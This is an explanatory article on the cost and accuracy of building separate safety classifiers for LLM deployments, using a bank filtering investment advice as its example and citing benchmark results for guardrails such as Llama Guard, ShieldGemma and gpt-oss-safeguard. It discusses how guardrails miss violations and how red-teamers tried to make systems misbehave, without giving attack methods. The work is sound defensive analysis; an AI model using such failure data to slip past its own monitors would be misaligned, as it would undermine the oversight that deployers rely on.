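# Building a separate safety classifier for each risk: what custom guardrails cost to make and maintain

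## What a safety classifier does, and the ways to get one for a new risk

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that checks the text going into or out of the model and can block, flag or redirect it. Most guardrails contain a safety classifier, a model used only to judge whether a piece of text breaks a rule. Companies keep this check separate partly because they often cannot change the main model. Training it may cost too much, or they may rent it from another firm through an online interface (an API), as Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024) note in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*.

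Ready-made classifiers usually recognise violence, hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, but a company's concerns can be much narrower. For example, a bank might need to stop its customer assistant from answering "Should I buy this fund today?" The question is harmless in most other products, but at the bank an answer could amount to investment advice, which financial regulators watch closely. Most general classifiers were not designed to catch such questions, so the bank needs another filter, and it will probably need more later, perhaps for tax advice or remarks about competitors. Whether it should build a separate classifier each time depends on how much data, computing, skilled labour and upkeep each one requires.

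### Where the check happens

A guardrail can read the user's request, the model's answer, or both. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the input check is meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's rules) and requests for personal data. Blocking a request early also saves the cost of running the main model. The output check catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, but the product may have to hold text back until the check has finished. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of its guardrail that can shorten this wait by judging an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) while the main model is still producing it.

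Some risks occur only in requests or only in answers. IBM's guardrail models, described in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024), look for jailbreaking only in requests, and for claims that the supplied documents do not support only in answers. The bank's risk can appear in both. An input check can catch a customer asking outright whether to buy a fund. But if a customer asks what the fund invests in and the assistant adds, unprompted, that now is a good time to buy, only an output check can catch the recommendation. An input check would also block a customer's request for advice even when the assistant would have correctly replied that it cannot advise but a human adviser can.

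### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

A classifier usually produces a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of violation. In a conventional classifier a final layer computes this number from the model's internal representation of the text. Where the classifier is itself a language model that writes words, developers can take the score from the probabilities of its first word. Padhi and colleagues instruct their model to answer "Yes" (the risk is present) or "No". They then look at the 20 likeliest first tokens, add up the probabilities of all the variants of "yes", do the same for "no", and compute

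risk score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.22, the score is 0.66 / 0.88, or 0.75. This can be read as a 75% chance of a violation only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. Achintalwar and colleagues found that their classifiers were often overconfident.

The guardrail flags anything that scores above a set threshold. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the French developer Mistral's documentation for its filters, gives the example of a request that scores 0.3 for sexual content. The threshold for that category is 0.1, so the guardrail blocks the request. The same request scores 0.05 for self-harm, which is below that category's threshold and would not have led to a block on its own. Mistral chooses default thresholds from its own test data and lets customers set others, but warns that they may have to recalibrate when it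 updates the model.

To judge a filter, its owner needs a set of items with known answers. Suppose the bank collects 1,000 requests, of which 50 violate its rule, and runs a filter over them:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true violations that the filter catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. (Some sources give specificity instead, the share of harmless items that pass, which is 96%.) Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations, 40 of 78, or about 51%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

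F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.625. Simple accuracy would be a poor guide, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of these requests.

Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. At a lower threshold, the bank's filter might catch 47 of the 50 violations but flag 150 harmless requests, giving 94% recall and about 24% precision. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If 5 in 1,000 requests were violations instead of 50, a filter with the same 80% recall and 4% false-positive rate would catch 4 and wrongly flag about 40, so roughly one flag in eleven would be correct. Real violations can be much rarer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI.

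### Category, taxonomy and policy

AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, shows how a bank with this problem might block a topic named "Investment Advice", with "Should I invest in gold?" as a sample phrase. Investment advice is a risk category, which is a kind of content, defined in writing, that a deployment must catch. A taxonomy is the list of risk categories that a guardrail was built to recognise. A policy is the set of written rules that define what counts as a violation in a particular deployment.

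A taxonomy is different from a policy, though people often confuse them, and the difference matters for cost. In *Llama Guard*, the paper on Meta's guardrail of that name, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) use the taxonomy to define the classes and separate guidelines to determine what is allowed within each class. Two companies can therefore share a category but allow different things in it. The benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a category for specialised advice that includes financial advice, which a model may give if it adds a disclaimer. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, doubt that this rule would suit a financial firm. Their own taxonomy, written at the financial data company Bloomberg, has a category that covers any answer on whether to buy, sell or hold a financial instrument,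 along with price forecasts and suggestions about timing. The answer "I would buy it, but this is not financial advice" might pass under the MLCommons rule, even though a bank would want it blocked.

Even the bank can't simply adopt the Bloomberg list, because Gehrmann and colleagues wrote it for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers, and they say that banks may have other considerations. A short definition isn't enough either. AWS's example covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about allocating funds to generate returns. Read literally, that includes a customer asking which of the bank's savings accounts pays the most interest, which the bank presumably wants its assistant to answer, and AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition. AWS also describes a banking application that blocks *illegal* investment advice. That rule is much narrower,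 but it is harder to apply because someone has to know the law. The bank has to decide which of these rules it means before it can build or buy a classifier.

### From toxicity filters to written policies

Early filters had a limited target. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective to help websites reduce toxicity (roughly, rudeness that drives people out of a discussion) in their comment sections. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to measure the toxicity of their models' output and to remove harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The service closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

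OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, described by Markov and colleagues, covered more risks. It gave separate scores for eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three. OpenAI still chose the categories. In December 2023, Inan and colleagues complained that the available moderation tools each enforced one fixed policy and didn't distinguish a user's request from an assistant's answer. To make Llama Guard, they fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), meaning that they trained it further on examples of this one task. They had about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses and kept a quarter of them for testing. Llama Guard has six categories, none of them financial, but its instructions include the list of categories as ordinary text, so its users can edit the list without further training.

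That feature was an early step towards guardrails that take their rules from the deployer. A year later, Granite Guardian's instructions had a slot for a new risk definition. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models made to apply whatever policy a developer writes. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI first developed the method for its own products. Other guardrails still use fixed lists. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, also from October 2025, lists nine built-in categories, and the Artificial Analysis comparison includes current models of both types.

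### Four ways to cover the bank's risk

The bank can train a dedicated classifier, a small model that detects investment advice and nothing else. At IBM, Achintalwar and colleagues gather or generate labelled examples of a harm, then fine-tune a language model with around 30 million parameters. It is similar to BERT, an older and much smaller kind of model than today's chat models. Where they had no suitable dataset, they used a larger model to write synthetic examples and labelled those by hand. Such a classifier learns the rule from examples labelled as violations or as harmless, rather than from the policy itself, and OpenAI writes of curating thousands of them. The bank therefore needs examples, people who can label them consistently, and engineers to train, test and host the model. The examples must include hard negatives, which are harmless texts that closely resemble violations, such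 as "What fee does this fund charge?"

With a fixed-taxonomy guardrail, the bank does not have to train a classifier. The maker has already trained one on its own list of categories (the Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million examples), and the bank hopes that it also works for investment advice. The bank still has to find the nearest category, choose a threshold and test the filter on its own traffic. Some lists have a category that is fairly close. Mistral has one named "Financial", for tailored financial advice, and NVIDIA's list includes "Unauthorized Advice". Often no category is close. Neither Qwen3Guard's nine categories nor the eleven in *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, include financial advice. Even a suitable category has to be switched on. In one walkthrough, Mistral uses a request for advice on a startup investment as its example of a *safe* message, because the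 hypothetical customer checks for only five other categories. The guardrails built into Mistral's chat service also check only requests, so the bank would have to call the moderation service itself to screen answers.

With a policy-reading guardrail, the bank writes down its rule and sends it to the model with each piece of content. One such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short borderline examples. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page. The bank therefore needs somebody who can state its rule precisely, labelled cases to test the wording on, and enough computing power to run a fairly large model on whatever it decides to check.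 AWS sells a hosted service that requires less writing. The bank supplies a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, five sample phrases, and can turn the check on separately for requests and answers.

The remaining option is to add an output to a model that serves many risks. A classification head is a small output layer that turns a model's internal state into a score for one risk category. OpenAI's 2022 model has eight of them on a single shared language model, and investment advice could in principle be a ninth. Each head is tiny compared with the model beneath it. For an internal state of 4,096 numbers, a head of the shape that Markov and colleagues describe has about a million parameters. A probe works in a similar way but reads the internal activations of a model that is already running, which could be the bank's assistant, so no second large model has to process the text.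 For either one, the bank still needs labelled examples of investment advice, as it would for a dedicated classifier. It also needs access to the inside of the shared model, which it normally won't have if it rents its assistant through an API.

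## What can be calculated: errors, test data and running costs as the number of filters grows

Suppose the bank eventually has twelve filters, including one for investment advice, one for tax advice and one for remarks about competitors. Each has a false-positive rate of 1%, which might be acceptable for a single filter. But a harmless request reaches the assistant only if all twelve let it pass, so together they can block far more than 1% of harmless requests.

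### How false alarms add up

The simplest calculation assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently, so that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another any more or less likely. If each of k filters has a false-positive rate of f, a harmless request passes one filter with probability 1 − f and all of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The share of harmless requests that the bank blocks is therefore

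1 − (1 − f)^k.

With twelve filters at 1%, this comes to 11.4%. If the bank also runs all twelve on the assistant's answers, it has 24 checks, and 21.4% of harmless exchanges set off at least one. With the request checks alone, a customer who asks ten harmless questions has about a 70% chance of being blocked at least once. To keep the total at 1% of harmless requests, each filter could wrongly block only about 0.084% of them.

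*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same assumption to layers of defence. In its illustrative model, the assistant refuses a certain attack 60% of the time, an input classifier stops it 70% of the time and an output filter stops it 50% of the time. Only 6% of the attacks (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) get through, but the two guardrails wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. Each guardrail in that model adds false alarms but also stops more of the same attack. The bank's filters detect different things, so a tax filter adds false alarms without making the bank more likely to catch investment advice.

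Real filters are unlikely to be fully independent. Whatever the overlap between their mistakes, though, the total has to lie between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates:

max(f₁, …, fₖ) ≤ share blocked ≤ f₁ + … + fₖ.

The total is lowest when all the filters flag the same requests, and highest when no two flag the same request. For the bank, the limits are 1% and 12%, so the 11.4% estimate, which assumes the filters are independent, is close to the worst case.

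Some evidence suggests that classifiers share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared several cheap classifiers for jailbreaks. Two of them, a simple word-frequency model and a small neural network, each got about 4% of the test prompts wrong, and 23% of their errors overlapped. If the errors had been independent, only about 2% to 4% would have overlapped, depending on how overlap is counted, though the paper describes the two models' failures as largely separate. Both classifiers were built to detect jailbreaks, however, and a tax filter and a competitor filter may share fewer errors.

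The bank can set a safe limit without knowing how much the filters overlap. If it divides its 1% allowance by twelve and holds each filter to 0.083%, together they can't wrongly flag more than 1% of harmless requests. This is barely stricter than the 0.084% limit it would set if the filters' errors were independent. If the filters overlap a lot, the bank loses recall by setting a stricter limit than it needs. It can avoid this by running all twelve on the same sample of harmless requests and counting the requests flagged by at least one filter.

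Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) reports results for a guardrail with nine classification heads. The guardrail's versions flagged an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless user queries. If the heads made mistakes independently, an error rate of only 0.4% to 0.6% per head would produce these combined rates.

### When violations are rare

If a share p of requests are violations and the filter has recall r, the number of false alarms for every violation caught is

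f × (1 − p) / (r × p).

Suppose 0.01% of requests are violations and a filter catches all of them, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, it would catch 100 violations and flag 9,999 harmless requests, or about 100 false alarms per catch. Gehrmann and colleagues give the same example and conclude that such a guardrail would be infeasible. With 80% recall, there would be about 125 false alarms per catch. To have only one false alarm per catch, a filter with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

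Published test results can make a filter look much better than this, because violations are far more common in test sets than in ordinary traffic. In the main jailbreak test by Majhi and colleagues, 55% of the prompts were malicious. One classifier had 97.8% precision and 95.9% recall, which imply a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. If only 0.01% of requests were malicious, the same classifier would raise about 275 false alarms for every malicious request it caught, and its precision would be below 0.4%.

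Adding filters doesn't worsen this ratio as long as each new risk is as common as the first. But the bank will probably deal with its most common risks first. If the twelfth risk is ten times rarer than the first, a filter with the same 1% false-positive rate makes about 1,000 false blocks per catch. Later filters therefore need lower false-positive rates to be as worthwhile as the early ones.

Alternatively, the bank can send flagged requests to a second, more careful check instead of blocking them immediately. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers with high recall pick out relevant content and a reasoning model then reviews it. If the second check cleared 95% of the false alarms and still blocked every true violation, the number of false blocks per violation caught would fall from 100 to five. The 95% is an assumption and may be optimistic, because the second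 check would mainly see requests that the first had wrongly flagged, and it may be less accurate on those than on ordinary requests.

### How much test data each filter needs

The bank has to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.084% before relying on it. If a filter's true false-positive rate is f and the bank tests it on n harmless items, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/f, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the bank tests 3,000 harmless items and sees no false alarms, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. To show that the rate is below 0.084%, it needs about 3,600 items with no false alarms.

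A good filter can easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.042%, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,600 items. The bank can allow for a few false alarms by using a larger sample. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 4,700 items if it sees one false alarm and about 6,300 if it sees two.

Recall needs a separate set of true violations. If a filter catches 90 out of 100, the usual approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is

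1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.059,

or about 6 percentage points either way. The true recall could plausibly be 84% or 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many violations, and a margin of 2 points takes about 860.

Many published tests are too small for such fine distinctions. Gehrmann and colleagues used 649 ordinary business queries to measure false alarms. A filter that flags none of them could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 0.46%, more than five times the bank's limit. Their discrimination category had only ten unsafe inputs, and a filter that caught all ten could still have an actual recall as low as 74%. XSTest, one of the sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 250 safe prompts, so flagging none of them rules out only false-alarm rates above about 1.2%.

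With twelve risk categories, three languages and checks on both requests and answers, the bank has 72 combinations to test. At 100 violations each, it needs 7,200 labelled violations just to estimate recall for each combination to within about 6 percentage points. It can't assume the English results hold for the other languages, because a filter may make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

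All twelve filters can share the same harmless items. At 3,600 for each language and position, the bank needs 21,600 in total, compared with about 260,000 if every filter had its own set. To show only that the twelve filters together block less than 1% of requests in one language, 300 harmless requests are enough, provided that no filter flags any of them. Each filter still needs its own hard negatives, since a question about a fund's fees does little to test the tax filter.

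Collecting real violations is harder. If 0.01% of requests are violations, the bank would have to read about a million randomly sampled requests to find 100. It will instead have to search for likely cases, ask people to write them or generate them with a language model. The margin of error then applies to those examples, and real customers may phrase their requests differently.

### What it costs to run one filter or twelve

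Majhi and colleagues estimate the running cost of a small classifier from its time per request and the hourly price of a rented machine:

cost per million requests = hourly price × milliseconds per request / 3.6.

They print the divisor as 3,600, but 3.6 gives their results for the models that run on graphics processors. DeBERTa-v3, a model similar to BERT, takes 27.5 milliseconds per request on a machine they price at $1.006 an hour, so a million requests cost $7.68. The same number costs $13.54 with Gemma-2B, a small language model, and less than $0.20 with the word-frequency model, which runs on an ordinary processor.

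These estimates could be too high because Majhi and colleagues ran one request at a time, and processing several together is usually cheaper. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 45.78 milliseconds for a single request but 6.64 milliseconds per item in batches of 64. The estimates could also be too low, because Majhi and colleagues timed the larger models on a more powerful graphics processor than the one in the machine they priced, and assumed that the machine would never be idle.

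For a small deployment, hosting twelve filters costs almost the same as hosting one, because the machine is idle most of the time. Keeping it on all month costs about $734, but with a million requests a month, DeBERTa-v3 would use it for less than eight hours. Twelve such classifiers could share the machine and use only about 92 hours.

At high volumes, a shared model with many heads has a clear advantage because it processes the text only once. *PGuard* combines the calculations for its nine heads into two matrix multiplications instead of eighteen. It works as a probe on the main model, and in a test with a 122-billion-parameter model it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total time. If the computing for a million requests cost $2,000, and costs rose in proportion to time, the guardrail would add about $16 to $45.

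A policy-reading guardrail costs more because it processes the policy as well as the request, and usually writes out some reasoning. Groq's *Day Zero Support for OpenAI Open Safety Model* lists the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. If the policy is 500 tokens (the middle of the range OpenAI recommends), the request is 200 tokens, and the reasoning and verdict together are 200 tokens, a million checks cost $52.50 for input and $60 for output, or $112.50 in total.

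Twelve policies cost $1,350 if the bank makes a separate call for each. Putting all twelve in one prompt would cost about $525, assuming the output stays the same length, and Groq's discount of up to 50% on repeated policy text could cut this to about $300. But OpenAI found that adding policies to a prompt caused "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy.

Amazon's hosted service is priced differently. Customers pay for each *type* of policy they switch on, so by these terms twelve denied topics cost no more than one. AWS cut the price of denied topics to $0.15 per 1,000 text units (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). A text unit is up to 1,000 characters according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, which lists prices in euros and puts the same check at about €0.26. Checking answers costs extra. A short request followed by a 1,500-character answer uses three text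 units, which comes to $450 per million exchanges at the dollar price.

The table compares the routes for checking a million short requests, but not the answers to them. It assumes that the trained classifiers run on fully used machines and that extra heads add negligible cost.

| Route | One risk | Twelve risks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate DeBERTa-v3 classifiers | $8 | $92 |
| One DeBERTa-sized model with a head for each risk | $8 | about $8 |
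| Policy reader, one call per policy | $113 | $1,350 |
| Policy reader, all policies in one call | $113 | $525 |
| AWS denied topics | $150 | $150 |

Filters also add a delay that customers notice. If the filters run in parallel, the total delay is roughly that of the slowest one. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes running checks on requests this way. Twelve DeBERTa-v3 classifiers run one after another would take about a third of a second. A policy reader that generates 1,000 tokens a second, the speed Groq advertises, needs about 0.2 seconds just to write 200 tokens.

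A model with a shorter delay isn't always cheaper to run. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) timed several guardrails on 1,024-token texts. Median delays were 9 to 34 milliseconds for encoder models, which score the text without writing anything, and 72 to 309 milliseconds for guardrails that generate their verdicts as text. Their largest encoder processed about 51 texts a second, while an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA guardrail processed 62, even though its delay was almost four times as long. The two ran on different serving software, which may partly explain this result. The bank should therefore use throughput to estimate cost, and check delay separately to see how long customers would wait.

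### When training pays for itself

A dedicated classifier costs more to build than a policy costs to write, but less to run. Let F be the extra cost of building it, and let c_policy and c_trained be the two running costs per request. Training pays for itself after

F / (c_policy − c_trained)

requests. This leaves out upkeep, which the bank pays every year. If the classifier lasts T years before it has to be rebuilt, and costs U more per year to maintain than the policy does, the break-even volume per year is

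(F / T + U) / (c_policy − c_trained).

The policy-reading route also needs upkeep, so U is only the difference in upkeep. The bank has to keep testing even a hosted service, because AWS updates its underlying models automatically and advises customers to keep validating their guardrails.

Suppose an investment-advice classifier costs $30,000 more to build than a policy costs to write and test, mostly for engineers and labelling, and that it lasts two years and costs an extra $10,000 a year to maintain. These three figures are illustrative. In the table, the classifier costs about $105 less to run per million requests. Ignoring upkeep, the bank would break even after a total of about 286 million requests. With upkeep, it would need about 239 million requests in each of the two years, or roughly 650,000 a day. If the bank also has to keep a machine on all year for the classifier, it would need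 about 300 million a year.

A bank with a million requests a month would pay $1,350 a year to check them all with a policy reader, compared with $25,000 a year to build and maintain the classifier, not including hosting.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Alternative values | Break-even volume (million requests a year) |
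|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extra cost of building | $30,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 | 143 to 572 |
| Years before rebuilding | 2 | 4 to 1 | 167 to 382 |
| Extra upkeep per year | $10,000 | $2,500 to $50,000 | 167 to 620 |
| Output tokens per check | 200 | 1,000 to 20 | 73 to 492 |
| Share of requests sent to the policy reader | 100% | 10% | 6,700 |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.075 | $10 to $0.035 | 1.7 to 558 |

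The price of the model that reads the policy affects the break-even point most. The range in the last row comes from CloudZero, a firm that helps companies manage cloud spending, which found prices from $0.035 to $10 per million input tokens on Amazon's model service in August 2026. The calculation assumes output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, as they do at Groq. A dedicated classifier pays for itself at fewer than two million requests a year when compared with the most expensive model, but may need hundreds of millions when compared with a cheap one.

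Running costs also depend heavily on the share of requests that reach the policy reader. OpenAI recommends using small classifiers to select which content goes to gpt-oss-safeguard. If a very cheap first filter passed on only 10% of requests, the policy reader would cost little more to run than the dedicated classifier, and the bank would need about 6.7 billion requests a year to justify building the dedicated classifier. The same first filter could serve several financial risks, because it only has to recognise the subject.

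Building all twelve classifiers is harder to justify than building one. If each costs the same to build and maintain, the bank pays $300,000 a year for all twelve. A policy reader with all twelve policies in one prompt costs only about $433 more per million requests to run than the twelve classifiers, so the break-even point rises to about 690 million requests a year. Sharing engineers, data or a base model between the classifiers would lower the break-even point.

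These sums assume that both routes are equally accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and accuracy can easily matter more than computing costs. Suppose one in fifty wrongly blocked customers phones the bank, and each call costs $5. Each wrong block then costs $0.10 on average, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate is worth $100 per million requests, almost as much as the saving from training.

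Detecting such a small difference also takes a lot of test data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, the bank would need roughly 23,500 harmless items for each filter, if it tested the filters on separate samples. The cost of missed violations is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what a regulator or a court would do about bad investment advice.

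### When test results do not carry over

The formulas take false-positive rates and recall as given, and the margins of error assume that future traffic resembles the test set. Either assumption can be badly wrong. In the comparison by Majhi and colleagues, one classifier caught 95.9% of jailbreaks when the training and test prompts came from the same mix of sources, but only 26% when they trained it on four sources and tested it on five others. The second test set contained 3,196 malicious prompts, so the sampling error on the 26% figure is small, but no one could have predicted such low recall from the first test. The small neural network did much better, with 97.5% recall on the new sources.

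False-positive rates can change in the same way. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic. Low false-positive rates on another benchmark did not carry over to these requests. The paper's reference probes blocked 9 to 18 of them, or 13% to 26%.

A bank's customers routinely ask harmless questions close to a forbidden topic. If 5% of their requests are legitimate questions about funds and the investment-advice filter blocks 13% of those, it wrongly blocks 0.65% of all requests, even if it makes no other mistakes. That is almost eight times the 0.084% limit for each of the twelve filters.

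## Tests of ready-made guardrails on risks they were not built for

A ready-made guardrail saves the bank from training a classifier only if it recognises investment advice. Since 2025, several research groups have tested existing guardrails on financial, medical and legal risks that their makers had not planned for, and in languages other than English.

### Bloomberg's test on financial questions

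The test closest to the bank's problem comes from Bloomberg, where Gehrmann and colleagues wrote a taxonomy of 14 risk categories for financial firms. One category, "Financial Services Impartiality", covers investment advice and help with transactions, such as suggesting a broker. Three others cover misconduct (insider trading, market manipulation, bribery), leaks of confidential information, and claims built on a false premise. Seven more cover personal data, defamation, discrimination, offensive language, jailbreaking, advice on non-financial matters, and anything else unrelated to the business. "Social media headline risk" covers the violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm that general guardrails usually screen for. The remaining two are placeholders for rules that apply only in one jurisdiction or to one product.

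The test data came from four red-teaming events, where participants including security specialists, AI engineers and finance staff tried to make several systems misbehave. The systems answer financial questions from news and company filings. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the items by majority vote, and two subject specialists labelled another 2,337. This produced 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe. Specialists also wrote the 649 ordinary business queries, which a good guardrail should never flag.

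Gehrmann and colleagues tested four guardrails on this data: Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. They ran each one first with its own categories, then again with definitions of the missing financial categories added to its prompt. The arrow in the table shows the change between the two runs.

| Guardrail | Recall, all unsafe inputs | Recall, investment advice and transactions | Ordinary queries flagged |
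|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 7% → 2% | 1% → 1% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% → 23% | 32% → 35% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% → 22% | 5% → 16% | 0.5% → 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% → 35% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 32.8% |

The guardrails did worse on outputs. With their own categories, they caught between 1% and 12% of unsafe answers. ShieldGemma caught 25% with the added categories, but 82% of the answers it flagged were harmless.

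ShieldGemma caught 73% of requests for investment advice, but if 1% of the bank's requests were for such advice, it would wrongly flag about 44 harmless requests for each one it caught. Llama Guard 3 with its own categories would wrongly flag fewer than one per catch, but would miss two thirds of the requests for advice. Its low false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single flagged query out of 649. The true rate could be as high as 0.7%.

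The guardrails' overall recall would probably be higher on a bank's traffic than in these tests. The unsafe inputs included 1,687 jailbreak attempts, and Gehrmann and colleagues did not test Meta's separate model for those. Red-teamers also try harder than customers to get round a filter. But clever attacks don't explain the poor results on investment advice, since almost every model missed plain questions such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the US stock market).

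### Why adding the category to the prompt did not work

Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had tied each model to its own taxonomy. A guardrail trained on the same few categories may learn to recognise that content directly instead of comparing each text with the written definitions, so new definitions would have little effect. The original Llama Guard got worse when given a longer list of categories. Its recall on headline risk, which Meta had designed it to catch, fell from 23% to 1%.

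ShieldGemma did respond to the new definitions, but it seems to have flagged inputs for their subject rather than for breaking the rule. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 12% of the harmless red-team inputs, compared with 33% of the ordinary business queries. Some of the red-team inputs had nothing to do with finance, while the ordinary queries were typical questions for a financial assistant. A bank that tested ShieldGemma only on red-team data would therefore have badly underestimated how often it wrongly flags ordinary queries.

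AEGIS might also have caught more than 16% with a fuller definition. The one that Gehrmann and colleagues print for it forbids help with transactions, such as suggesting brokers or trading strategies, but does not mention the other half of the category, advice on whether to buy, sell or hold.

Another possible cause is the format of the input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on PolicyGuardBench, where the model has to judge behaviour against a policy supplied with each case. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of only 0.04. They then used their own training method to fine-tune it on 1,000 publicly available safety cases, which a language model had rewritten in several forms, including conversations and records of an AI agent's actions. Its F1 rose to 0.65, although this training did not teach it the benchmark's policies. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same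 data raised it to 0.55. Much of the original failure therefore came from unfamiliar formats rather than unfamiliar rules. Pham and colleagues do not claim that their model would cope with entirely new kinds of risk.

### Tests built from regulations and technical terms

Three of the four guardrails in the Bloomberg study now have successors. Meta has released Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA has trained a newer AEGIS model on a second version of its data. The fourth, ShieldGemma, dates from 2024.

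*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, including Llama Guard 4, on a dataset built from written rules instead of attacks. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media, and GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 specific rules from them. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, along with harmless texts on the same subjects. The dataset has more than 100,000 items.

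On the financial items, F1 ranged from 0 for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety to 0.90 for the smaller of two Granite Guardian models from IBM. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.59. This is worse than it sounds, because a filter that flagged everything would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Assuming such a balance, one can roughly work out each guardrail's false-positive rate from its F1 and recall:

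| Guardrail | Violations flagged | Harmless texts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 49% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion parameters) | 86% | 4% |

Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance, while Granite Guardian separated the two groups well. Some ready-made guardrails can evidently handle a field for which they have no dedicated category. But the financial risks in this dataset are mainly fraud, insider trading, money laundering and disinformation, which resemble the criminal activity that general guardrails already look for. In the Bloomberg tests, the four guardrails using their own categories also did better on misconduct, catching 16% to 43% of it but only 0% to 32% of investment advice. Granite Guardian's score is therefore weak evidence of whether it would catch a request for investment advice such as "Should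 I buy this fund today?"

Newer versions were not always better. On items drawn from the EU's AI Act, F1 fell from 0.48 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.37 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.05 for Llama Guard 4. A bank that relies on a ready-made guardrail would need to test each new version before upgrading.

Some harmful requests are hard to spot because they use technical language. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for ways to hide how risky the assets are. The researchers built a dataset of such cases in finance, medicine and law.

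The researchers took technical terms from Wikipedia and used automatic filters and three human reviewers to cut the list to 2,646. GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless requests about these terms, and other models wrote the answers. Three more language models labelled each item, and an item was kept only if at least two of them agreed on its category. The test set has 2,275 items. Authors with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the models, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers. No doctors or lawyers checked the other labels.

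On financial requests, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0, ShieldGemma had 0.02, and Llama Guard 3 had 0.74. The best existing guardrails, WildGuard and a stricter version of AEGIS, both scored 0.85. ExpGuard, which the researchers trained on their own data, scored 0.94.

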